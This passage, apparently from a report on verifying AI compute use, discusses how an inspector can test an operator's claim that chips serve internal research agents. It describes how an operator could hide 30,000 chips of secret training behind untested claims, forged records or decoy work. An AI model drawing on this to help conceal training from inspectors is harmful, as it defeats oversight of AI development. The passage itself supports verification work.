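Internal use is a flexible explanation, but the inspector can test it with the separate log and replays described earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether declared work makes sense for the organisation, and give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Few explanations will be that implausible, and an AI company would be expected to run research agents. The operator would have to support the claim with forged internal records or real agent work, and real agent work would take chips away from the hidden training, as decoys do.

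The reply therefore works only if the inspector accepts an explanation without testing it. In the imaginary cluster, an untested claim of internal use would hide all 30,000 chips.
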